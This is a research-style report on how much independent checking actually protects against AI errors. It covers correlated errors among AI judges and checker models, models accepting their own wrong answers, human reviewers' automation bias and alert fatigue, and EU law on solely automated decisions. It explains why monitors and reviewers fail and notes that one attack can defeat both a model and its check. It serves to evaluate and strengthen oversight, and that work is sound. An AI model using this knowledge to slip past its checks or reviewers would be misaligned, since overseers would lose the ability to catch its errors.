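The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. On two similar sets of questions, the majority did worse than the best judge. People often disagreed about these sentences, so the figure of 2.2 may not apply to clear-cut errors such as a wrong dose. But a hospital that checked each output with nine models would have no basis for counting them as nine layers of protection.

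Models that work differently can still make the same mistakes. Jev, a "decision model", returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev and three language models grade the same material, including essays and chatbot replies, against written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 242 of the language models' 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated the error. Independent errors would have produced about half as many repeats. For a second decision model, the repeat rate was 86.5%.

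Some of these errors are debatable. Several people had graded 72 of the 84 cases, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of those. Still, the overlap in errors limited how much a second opinion could help. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the others to one of the three language models. The system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence thresholds.

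In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI-written programs. They ran 48 programs on a million tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. The task called for the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

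Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Leaving it out would have lowered the single-program average to about 173. Voting was still useful to anyone who didn't know which program was bad, since no group of three failed more than 419 times.

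### When one model checks another's work

Some answers, such as the solution to an equation, are much easier to test than to find. Others can be checked only by solving the whole problem again, and a plausible first answer may bias the second attempt.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six fairly small models answered the questions, and then each judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, a risk reduction factor of only 1.4. The researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced them. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own, after adjusting for differences in how readily models accept answers and how hard errors are to spot.

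Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison, with 37 models and nine sets of problems, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured a check's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model is right 70% of the time and 80% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is ten percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from being checked by another model in the same family, and most from being checked by a model in a different family. Checking helped more on mathematics and logic problems than on the other tasks.

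Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models make similar errors across companies, because a stronger checking model is wrong less often overall, even if its errors resemble those of other strong models.

### Another vendor or model family

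Buying the check from another company is the easiest remedy. Kim and colleagues estimated how much this would help, after adjusting for the models' accuracy. Two models from the same company shared a wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. In a larger set of 349 models, the difference was 6.6 points. Both differences are small compared with the average rates of agreement on errors, 60% and 42% respectively.

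Ghanem explains that a vendor's name is weak evidence of independence because companies train on overlapping public text and may build their models from a common base. Two organisations can also license the same model. Ron and colleagues found a similar pattern in programs written by coding agents. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same tests in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents.

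Changing the model family reduces the correlation between errors, but this may prevent few joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. If the two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

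*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, it was higher for those pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

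These models made many errors, so a large part of the overlap was due to chance. With more accurate models, using different families would prevent a larger share of joint errors. Suppose each model accepts only 1% of false claims and the correlations stay the same. By the formula, two models from the same family would both accept about 0.37% of false claims, and two from different families would both accept about 0.27%, which is more than a quarter fewer joint errors. But the models from different families would still fail together about 27 times as often as independent models, which would both accept 0.01% of false claims.

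The benefit can be larger when the check reviews another model's own work, as in Lu and colleagues' study. A checking model from another family is less likely to accept an answer just because it resembles what it would have written itself. Gorbett and colleagues' test couldn't show this effect because none of the models had written the claims. Their results also suggest that accuracy should come before diversity. Reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their written output reduced joint acceptance of false claims from 13.3% to 9.1%, and almost all of that reduction came from each model making fewer errors, not from the models' errors being less correlated.

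### Different evidence

Judges performed much better in Ghafouri's tests when they were given better evidence. Judges given only the task and the agent's final answer wrongly flagged 56% of correct runs, and they couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged. For example, an agent that skips a required blood test can still report that it placed the order. Including the agent's actions helped a great deal, and adding the data the record system returned helped about as much again.

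Adding the agent's own reasoning didn't improve the results overall, and it lowered detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points. A developer who wants an independent check should therefore be cautious about showing it the model's justification for its output.

Hiding the proposed answer isn't enough either. When Jin and colleagues had a model solve a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time. They had more success with a narrower test, in which the model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, such as which side of the body a finding is on. It then checks the image for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. A refined version accepted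 wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best method that only hid the answer.

A second model will probably not detect an error in the evidence that both models read, such as a wrong patient weight in a hospital record. A separate measurement could expose the mistake.

### Fixed rules and proofs

Ghafouri's study also tested a deterministic set of rules, which caught 71% of the planted errors. A majority vote of the six judges caught 87%, and the rules and the vote together caught 97%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 3.8% of the errors, slightly more than the 3% they actually missed. By contrast, combining the six judges barely improved on the best one, because their errors largely overlapped.

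The rules caught every skipped laboratory test but none of the wrong clinical codes, all of which the judges caught. Every error that got past both was a misreported value. The result may overstate how well the rules work, since the same researcher wrote them and chose the errors. The study also couldn't measure the rules' false alarms, because Ghafouri had used the rules to select the correct runs.

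Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that software has a stated property for every input. Ghanem cites seL4, an operating system core whose developers proved that it follows its specification. The proof assumes that the hardware, the compiler and the start-up code work correctly. A developer could similarly prove that a dose check never releases more than ten units, but not that ten units is safe for a particular patient. Nobody can prove that a chatbot's advice isn't misleading without a mathematically precise definition of "misleading".

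### Why use a learned check at all?

Many regulated outputs are free text, and a list of rules covers only part of what can go wrong in them. In one of FinGuard's test cases, a customer asked to make fraud controls less sensitive for selected partners and insisted that nobody was trying to avoid compliance. A search for banned phrases would probably miss this request. A learned check can also adapt quickly to a new policy. FinGuard's further training on unfamiliar policies required only the policy documents, not human-labelled examples.

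A check can also be useful without being independent. If a learned check misses 20% of violations in general but 40% of those by a bank's own chatbot, it still stops the other 60%, so it reduces risk by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5. Whether the check is worth having depends on its false alarms and on what customers receive when it halts a reply. A single hostile input may also defeat both the chatbot and the check because, as Ghanem notes, attacks that work on one model often work on similar ones.

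The bank can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "this fee is above the legal limit" and "this fee is not above the legal limit". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. On three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models agreed on in their written answers were false. The method could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. It can't detect an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. The bank needs cases with known answers to find those errors.

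## Does a person who can override the system add a further safeguard?

A nurse may know that a patient hasn't eaten, but an insulin model and its output check can't take this into account unless someone has entered it in the record. Organisations therefore often count a person who can reject an output as one more safeguard. How much the person adds depends on their job, and "human oversight" can mean three different jobs.

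### Reviewing everything, reviewing flags and stopping the system

Someone who reviews every output sees the model's errors whether or not the software check caught them, so they can act as a separate safeguard. But this takes a lot of labour. If a group of hospitals uses a model for 10,000 insulin doses a day and each proper review takes six minutes, the reviews take 1,000 hours of staff time a day.

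Someone who reviews only flagged outputs has far less to do, but never sees the errors that the check missed. If a flagged dose goes ahead unless the reviewer steps in, the flag alone prevents nothing. The check and the reviewer then form a single safeguard that works only when both of them do, so they shouldn't be counted as two. If the check halts the dose instead, the reviewer can only confirm the halt or release the dose. Releasing good doses spares patients the harm of going without and makes a strict check tolerable, but releasing a bad dose lets through an error that the check had caught.

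Someone with the power to stop the whole system looks for patterns, such as a rise in low glucose readings on one ward, rather than judging single doses. They add protection by limiting how long a fault lasts. If 46 wrong doses a day get past the check and nobody notices for a week, about 320 reach patients before the system stops.

Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, argues that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on an independent judgment within the time available, and asks what happens to people who disagree with the system. NCC Group adds that operators should in a sense be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Applied to the three jobs, these requirements look like this:

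| | Reviews every output | Reviews flags | Can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough for each case before the output takes effect | Enough for each flag, even at the busiest hour | Regular time to study trends |
| Information | The facts of the case, not just the model's summary | The same facts and the reason for the flag | Rates of errors, flags and overrides |
| Competence | Able to decide without the model | Also knows when the check raises false alarms | Knows how the system fails and what can replace it |
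| Authority | To change one outcome | To reject or release one output | To stop the service without asking first |
| Protection | No penalty for working slowly | No penalty for disagreeing often | No penalty for a stop that proves unnecessary |

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that overseers are effective only if they can intervene, know enough, are in control of themselves and want to do the job properly. An exhausted reviewer does not meet all these conditions, even with an excellent screen and full authority.

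### Accepting wrong advice

People often accept a machine's wrong answer and disregard evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

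Doctors given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if those doctors did as well as the first group on the other half, they lost about 28 points on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the loss among doctors who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

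An earlier experiment with mammograms allows a rough estimate of a reviewer's risk reduction factor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%, compared with about 80% when it was right. If a correct rating counts as catching the error, the inexperienced radiologists reduced errors by a factor of 1.25 and the very experienced ones by 1.8. Both figures are far below 10, the limit for an ordinary control system in a process plant.

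The researchers set out to win the radiologists' trust, so these figures may be too pessimistic. A real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would soon lose that trust. But a product that was wrong in 1 of 100 cases might give its users even less reason to look closely.

Other studies found weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public, classed at most 9% of cases in either group as following incorrect advice.

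In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is good evidence against copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. A hospital therefore can't apply a miss rate from the literature to its own staff. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when outputs are hard to verify, so the hospital should be more worried about outputs of that kind, such as insulin doses.

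### Dismissing correct warnings

People who review flags can also err in the opposite direction. Many hospitals have software that warns prescribers about dangerous doses, allergies and drug combinations, and prescribers override most of the warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of alerts about drug combinations, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. A smaller analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%.

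An override may be right, so these rates don't measure how well people use the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides, many of which had experts judge whether the overrides were justified. In one intensive care study, clinicians overrode 93.0% of dose alerts, and experts judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. So out of every 100 alerts, clinicians heeded seven and wrongly dismissed about ten. Even if all seven deserved attention, clinicians acted on only about 40% of the alerts that deserved it.

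In a second intensive care study, clinicians overrode a similar share of dose alerts, 96.8%, but experts considered only 43.9% of those overrides appropriate. By the same calculation, the clinicians acted on at most 6% of the alerts that mattered. A manager who saw only the override rates would have thought the two units were similar.

These clinicians were responding to warnings about prescribers' own orders, which a prescriber has some reason to defend. A reviewer who had no part in the model's dose may be more willing to reject it, but will face the same false alarms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them insignificant, so about four mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. If the redesign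 kept all four important alerts, one alert in three now mattered instead of one in twelve.

Clinicians pay more attention to narrow warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and 4% when the patient had not. They presumably treated earlier use as a sign that the patient could tolerate the drug, though these counts can't show whether they were right.

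Software can sometimes use a patient's past tolerance of a drug to identify a false allergy alert before anyone sees it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a search of patients' records for earlier doses of the drug that had triggered the alert. If the hospital can remove false alerts this way, reviewers will have more time for the remaining ones and more reason to take them seriously.

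### Seeing the model's answer first

A reviewer who starts from the model's answer does not give an independent opinion. In the escape formula, the chance that the reviewer misses an error therefore depends on what the model proposed. A nurse who would have chosen four units of insulin may accept ten if the model proposes it.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) measured this pull, which psychologists call anchoring, by showing people a number before or after the background information for an estimate. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the number by the distance between the true value and the number. A result of 1 means the number had no pull, and 0 means people repeated it. The average was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came after the background. If the right dose were four units and the model proposed ten, a reviewer with the same tendency would settle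 on about 6.9 units after seeing the model's dose first, and about 5.9 after reading the chart first. Reading the chart first would help, but the reviewer's dose would still be about two units too high.

A reviewer who forms a judgment first can still abandon it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes "negative consultations", in which a person replaces an accurate first judgment with the system's wrong answer. The reviewer may also compromise. Someone who first thought of four units, then saw the system's figure of ten and weighted both equally, would settle on seven.

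Averaging two opinions can improve an estimate when both are roughly right, but it is a poor safeguard. If one recommended dose is four units and the other is ten, the gap is a sign of a serious mistake, and a final dose of seven hides it.

AI advice also makes people less willing to admit uncertainty. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without advice declined to answer 35% of the time, and those with advice only 1%. For a reviewer, "I don't know" is a useful answer because it can lead to another blood test or a second opinion. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants with advice still declined only 7% of the time, but they overrode the advice more often and got more answers right.

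### Human review of hiring and lending

Lawmakers often rely on a human reviewer to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of whether that works. In the test, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

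About a third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and Germans, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind they had, and warned that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, despite the warning.

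Yet the professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The professionals' own preferences continued to affect their choices with either AI. A reviewer can therefore let some of a model's bias through and add some of their own. A fairly weak influence from the model was enough to reverse which applicants lost out.

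In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, human reviewers mostly passed on an AI system's bias instead of correcting it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI systems that preferred some racial groups, and followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) adds that people without AI advice chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

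### Green's critique and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He argues that they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. In his view, the policies also do harm by creating a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and shifting the blame for failures onto the staff who operate them. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

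Green's own article contains some of the counter-evidence, noting that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also accepts that oversight sometimes works. But in an experiment, its authors found that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and repeated practice. They conclude that organisations should have to test human oversight. Green's position is similar, and both would reject an untested reviewer.

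Oversight also has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects it with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. A refused applicant may reasonably want a person to hear the case and answer for the result. That is a good reason to employ a reviewer, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong decisions, so it can't support a risk reduction factor. Whether a reviewer's involvement is legally meaningful is a separate question.

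### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. In the insulin example, the reviewer would read the chart and enter a dose before the software showed the model's dose. The reviewer may still abandon a correct dose after seeing a wrong one, so the hospital shouldn't let the reviewer settle a large difference alone. If the doses differ by more than, say, two units, the software could send the case to another clinician who has seen neither dose. This method takes the full review time for every case, so it suits rare and serious decisions, or a random sample of common ones.

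Explanations are less dependable. The same summary reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A list of the transactions behind a fraud alert may make checking easy enough, because the reviewer can look each one up, but a paragraph about why ten units seems right probably doesn't.

Warnings about the advice have had some success. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than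 the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light was in effect a learned check, because its colour came from the average rating of three language models from different families. If those models share the error in an answer, the doctor will see a reassuring light beside it.

A hospital can also plant errors to measure its own reviewers. If it adds five wrong doses a day to the queue, and blocks them from reaching patients, it will have 300 results after 60 days. If a reviewer catches 240 of them, the observed miss rate is 20%, and the true rate probably lies between 16% and 25%. As with tests of software, the result will understate the miss rate if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, but the trials described here used it only to measure performance.

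Rotating reviewers between tasks is a common suggestion, but none of these trials tested it. Rotation could plausibly reduce fatigue, but it wouldn't reduce the share of false alarms, so each new reviewer would have the same reason to start dismissing flags.

Measuring the quality of overrides has a better record, at least as a method. In the studies of drug alerts, experts who separately judged the same overrides agreed closely about which were appropriate. A hospital that uses this method should also sample the outputs that reviewers accepted, because automation bias can lead reviewers to accept wrong outputs. If reviewers record a judgment before they see the model's, the hospital can count how often they changed a correct judgment to match the model's wrong one.

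### A day with 250 flags

These remedies assume that somebody has time to review. In the earlier example of an insulin model and a check with overlapping weaknesses, the check flagged about 250 of 10,000 doses. If the 10,000 doses are one day's work and each flag takes six minutes to review, the reviews take 25 hours. Even a desk with one person always on duty would fall about an hour further behind each day.

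Suppose the hospitals have one reviewer, who works an eight-hour shift and gets through 80 flags. What happens to the other 170 depends on whether the check holds doses back. If unreviewed doses go ahead, the risk reduction factor of the check and reviewer together is:

1 / (1 − *s* × *r* × *q*)

*s* is the share of wrong doses the check flags, *r* is the share of flags the reviewer gets to, and *q* is the share of wrong doses the reviewer recognises among the flags they get to. In the example, the model produces 100 wrong doses a day and the check flags about 55 of them, so *s* is 0.55. The table applies when the reviewer takes flags in no particular order.

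| Flags reviewed | Wrong doses recognised | Wrong doses that reach patients | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 | All | 46 | 2.2 |
| All 250 | Half | 73 | 1.4 |
| 80 | All | 83 | 1.2 |
| 80 | Half | 91 | 1.1 |

Even a perfect team of reviewers can't raise the factor above 2.2, because the other 46 wrong doses never reach them. With a single reviewer who recognises half the errors, 91 of the 100 wrong doses still get through, even though the hospitals have a model, a check and a human override. If the reviewer tries to clear every flag in one shift, each flag gets less than two minutes, so *q* is likely to fall as *r* rises.

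If the check holds flagged doses until somebody reviews them, the unreviewed ones can't cause an overdose. But about 135 of the 170 flagged doses were correct, and the patients have to wait. A new dose is due every hour, so a review that takes more than an hour is useless, and patients need the ordinary insulin protocol while they wait.

Two people on duty round the clock would have 48 hours a day for 25 hours of work, which leaves room for busy periods but takes six eight-hour shifts a day. Improving the check may be cheaper. If the hospitals could remove half of the false alarms without losing any justified flags, about 154 flags a day would remain, and reviewing them would take just over 15 hours. The hospitals could also rank the flags by how much harm a wrong dose would do, so that any left unreviewed are the less dangerous ones. Central bankers have similar doubts about how much human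 review can do in finance.

### Knowledge outside the data

The best argument for a human reviewer is that people know things the model doesn't. Some clinicians said they overrode drug alerts because the patient wasn't pregnant, the list of medicines was out of date, or the dose warning depended on a weight missing from the record. The software lacked these facts, and a second AI model reading the same record would lack them too. In this respect, a nurse at the bedside may be more independent of the model than any machine-learned check.

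The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study similarly saw their value as the ability to judge an applicant's particular circumstances. But they also overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, so a reviewer's belief that a case is special isn't enough to justify an override. An organisation can ask reviewers to name the fact behind each override and then check a sample. A colleague can confirm a reason such as "The patient has started steroids", whereas "Will monitor", one of the most common reasons in the alert studies, doesn't show whether the override was sound.

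Reviewers who see only a screen lose most of this advantage. A hospital that wants the benefit should give the job to someone who can look at the patient or call the ward, and should include the time this takes in the six minutes.

People can also stop a system for reasons that nobody wrote into a check. A pharmacist who hears from three wards about shaky, sweating patients may suspect the insulin model before any software detects a pattern. NCC Group distinguishes between noticing a possible problem, confirming an error and stopping further harm, and different people may be responsible for each. So the nurse who first notices must know whom to tell, and that person must be able to stop the model at night without waiting for a manager. The hospital must also accept some unnecessary stops, because a pharmacist who is reprimanded for one may wait too long before the next.

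## What does the law require for automated decisions about people?

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications a week. Its software approves 800 and sends those customers their contracts, while an output check flags the other 200 for a loan officer. Nobody looks at the 800 applications that pass the check, so under European Union law those approvals are very probably automated decisions, even though the lender might say that people oversee its lending. A better output check wouldn't change that.

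### Approvals that nobody reviewed

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based only on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. If all three hold, Article 22 prohibits the decision in principle, even if the person never objects.

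The 800 approvals seem to meet all three conditions. Each leads to a contract, which is a legal effect, and Article 22 has no exemption for decisions that the customer welcomes. An approval can also harm the customer, for example if the software sets an interest rate that is too high.

An organisation may still automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The lender would probably rely on the contract. European data protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly, so the lender would have to show that less intrusive methods, such as reviewing more applications by hand, aren't realistic. The lender must also let customers ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. These rights give customers a remedy only if they ask for it after the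 decision, so a bad contract can take effect first.

The loan officer's work on the other 200 applications doesn't help an applicant whose own application got no human input. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, call this selective automation, where a process may have adequate human input in general but none for some of the people in it. They doubt that courts and regulators can find clear and consistent answers for many realistic multi-stage processes.

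*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) takes a firmer rule from later cases and from the work of the legal scholar Claudio Sarra. Under Sarra's test, a decision counts as solely automated unless the organisation can prove that a person intervened in that particular decision in a way that would have altered the outcome, so general monitoring isn't enough. Taken literally, the test wouldn't count a review by an officer who studies a file and agrees with the software, so it makes more sense to ask whether the officer could have changed the result. Either way, a manager who watches weekly approval rates hasn't intervened in any of the 800 approvals. If an officer properly reviews a random 40 of them before the contracts go out, the other 760 are still solely automated.

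Applicants are worse off if the lender reverses the process, so that software refuses 800 people and an officer sees only the most promising 200. Mike gives the example of recruitment software that keeps whole categories of applicants from reaching a human reviewer. Those applicants don't benefit from the human review, however careful it is.

### Why a software check doesn't help

An output check doesn't make a decision less automated, because the check is software too. This applies even to very simple rules. In 2019, Finland's data protection ombudsman found that the lender Svea Ekonomi had made automated decisions under Article 22 by excluding applicants on an age limit alone. A decision can also be solely automated when people wrote the rule. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority rejected the food-delivery company Foodinho's argument that its system wasn't solely automated because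 employees had set the parameters. The authority's reason was that software then applied those parameters to each rider without anyone looking at the case.

Making a software check independent in the engineering sense doesn't change whether a decision is solely automated either. A check from another vendor, with its own data and server, might cut the lender's errors by a factor of 10, but the 800 approvals would still be solely automated.

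The check can still help the lender comply. When national law authorises automated decisions, the CJEU requires safeguards that include technical measures to minimise errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. A deterministic check that stops an application with an impossible income figure is one such measure. But the court also lists human intervention as a minimum, so the lender needs both technical measures and human intervention.

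### When a flag settles the outcome

Under the SCHUFA judgment, the 200 flagged applications may be automated decisions too, even though an officer signs off each one. In that case, a lender had refused a loan to OQ, the woman who brought the case, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

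The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On that basis, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself the decision. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bureau wouldn't owe applicants an explanation of its scoring and the bank generally couldn't give them one.

If the lender's officers refuse 195 of the 200 flagged applications, the flag looks much like SCHUFA's score. But the court set no percentage, and a high refusal rate might only mean that the check is good at finding bad applications. The lender would need other evidence, such as the facts officers considered in each case and the reasons they recorded.

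Two national cases that Mike describes suggest what that evidence should cover. A Portuguese university planned to use software that monitored students through their webcams during exams and scored the likelihood of cheating. Professors would then decide whether to investigate. In 2021, the Portuguese authority still treated the process as automated, because the professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores and would tend to confirm them. In Spain, the authority accepted that CaixaBank's employees used their own judgment when they set credit terms from customer profiles, so Article 22 didn't apply. It still fined the bank €6 million, partly because the bank hadn't told customers enough about the profiles.

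The lender may have to explain the check as well as the model. Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna Bank in 2022 over its explanations of automated credit decisions. The authority required the bank to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. A deterministic check that refuses outright creates such circumstances. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the EU court required a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*. A company can't cite trade secrets to refuse all explanation, but a court or regulator may let it withhold some details.

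### The Uber drivers

The Amsterdam courts had to decide what a human reviewer contributes when software has already flagged someone for possible fraud. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud by drivers, and the company's risk team could then close their accounts. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment, reports that accounts were closed after two employees decided unanimously to do so. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this level of human review, which is more than many organisations provide.

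The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber said that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the appeal judges found no evidence that this review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples of staff contacting a driver after a temporary block and using that conversation to decide whether to close the account. Fountain Court Chambers, a group of English barristers, points out that the algorithmic decisions therefore counted as solely automated.

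The ruling depended on what Uber could prove, so it doesn't mean that two reviewers are never enough. The lender in the test case could therefore record what each officer looked at and whether the applicant had a chance to respond. Mike cites a survey of the case law that sets a demanding standard, under which a reviewer must be able to understand the output, hear the person affected and reach a different conclusion.

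In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Software had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated those with low ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority also found Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has appealed. According to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), Uber says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

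### A halt can be a decision too

The fine matters for anyone whose output check halts things automatically. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court held that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud fell outside Article 22, partly because Uber could reverse them. The Dutch authority now takes the opposite view of temporary deactivations, because drivers can't earn money through Uber while deactivated.

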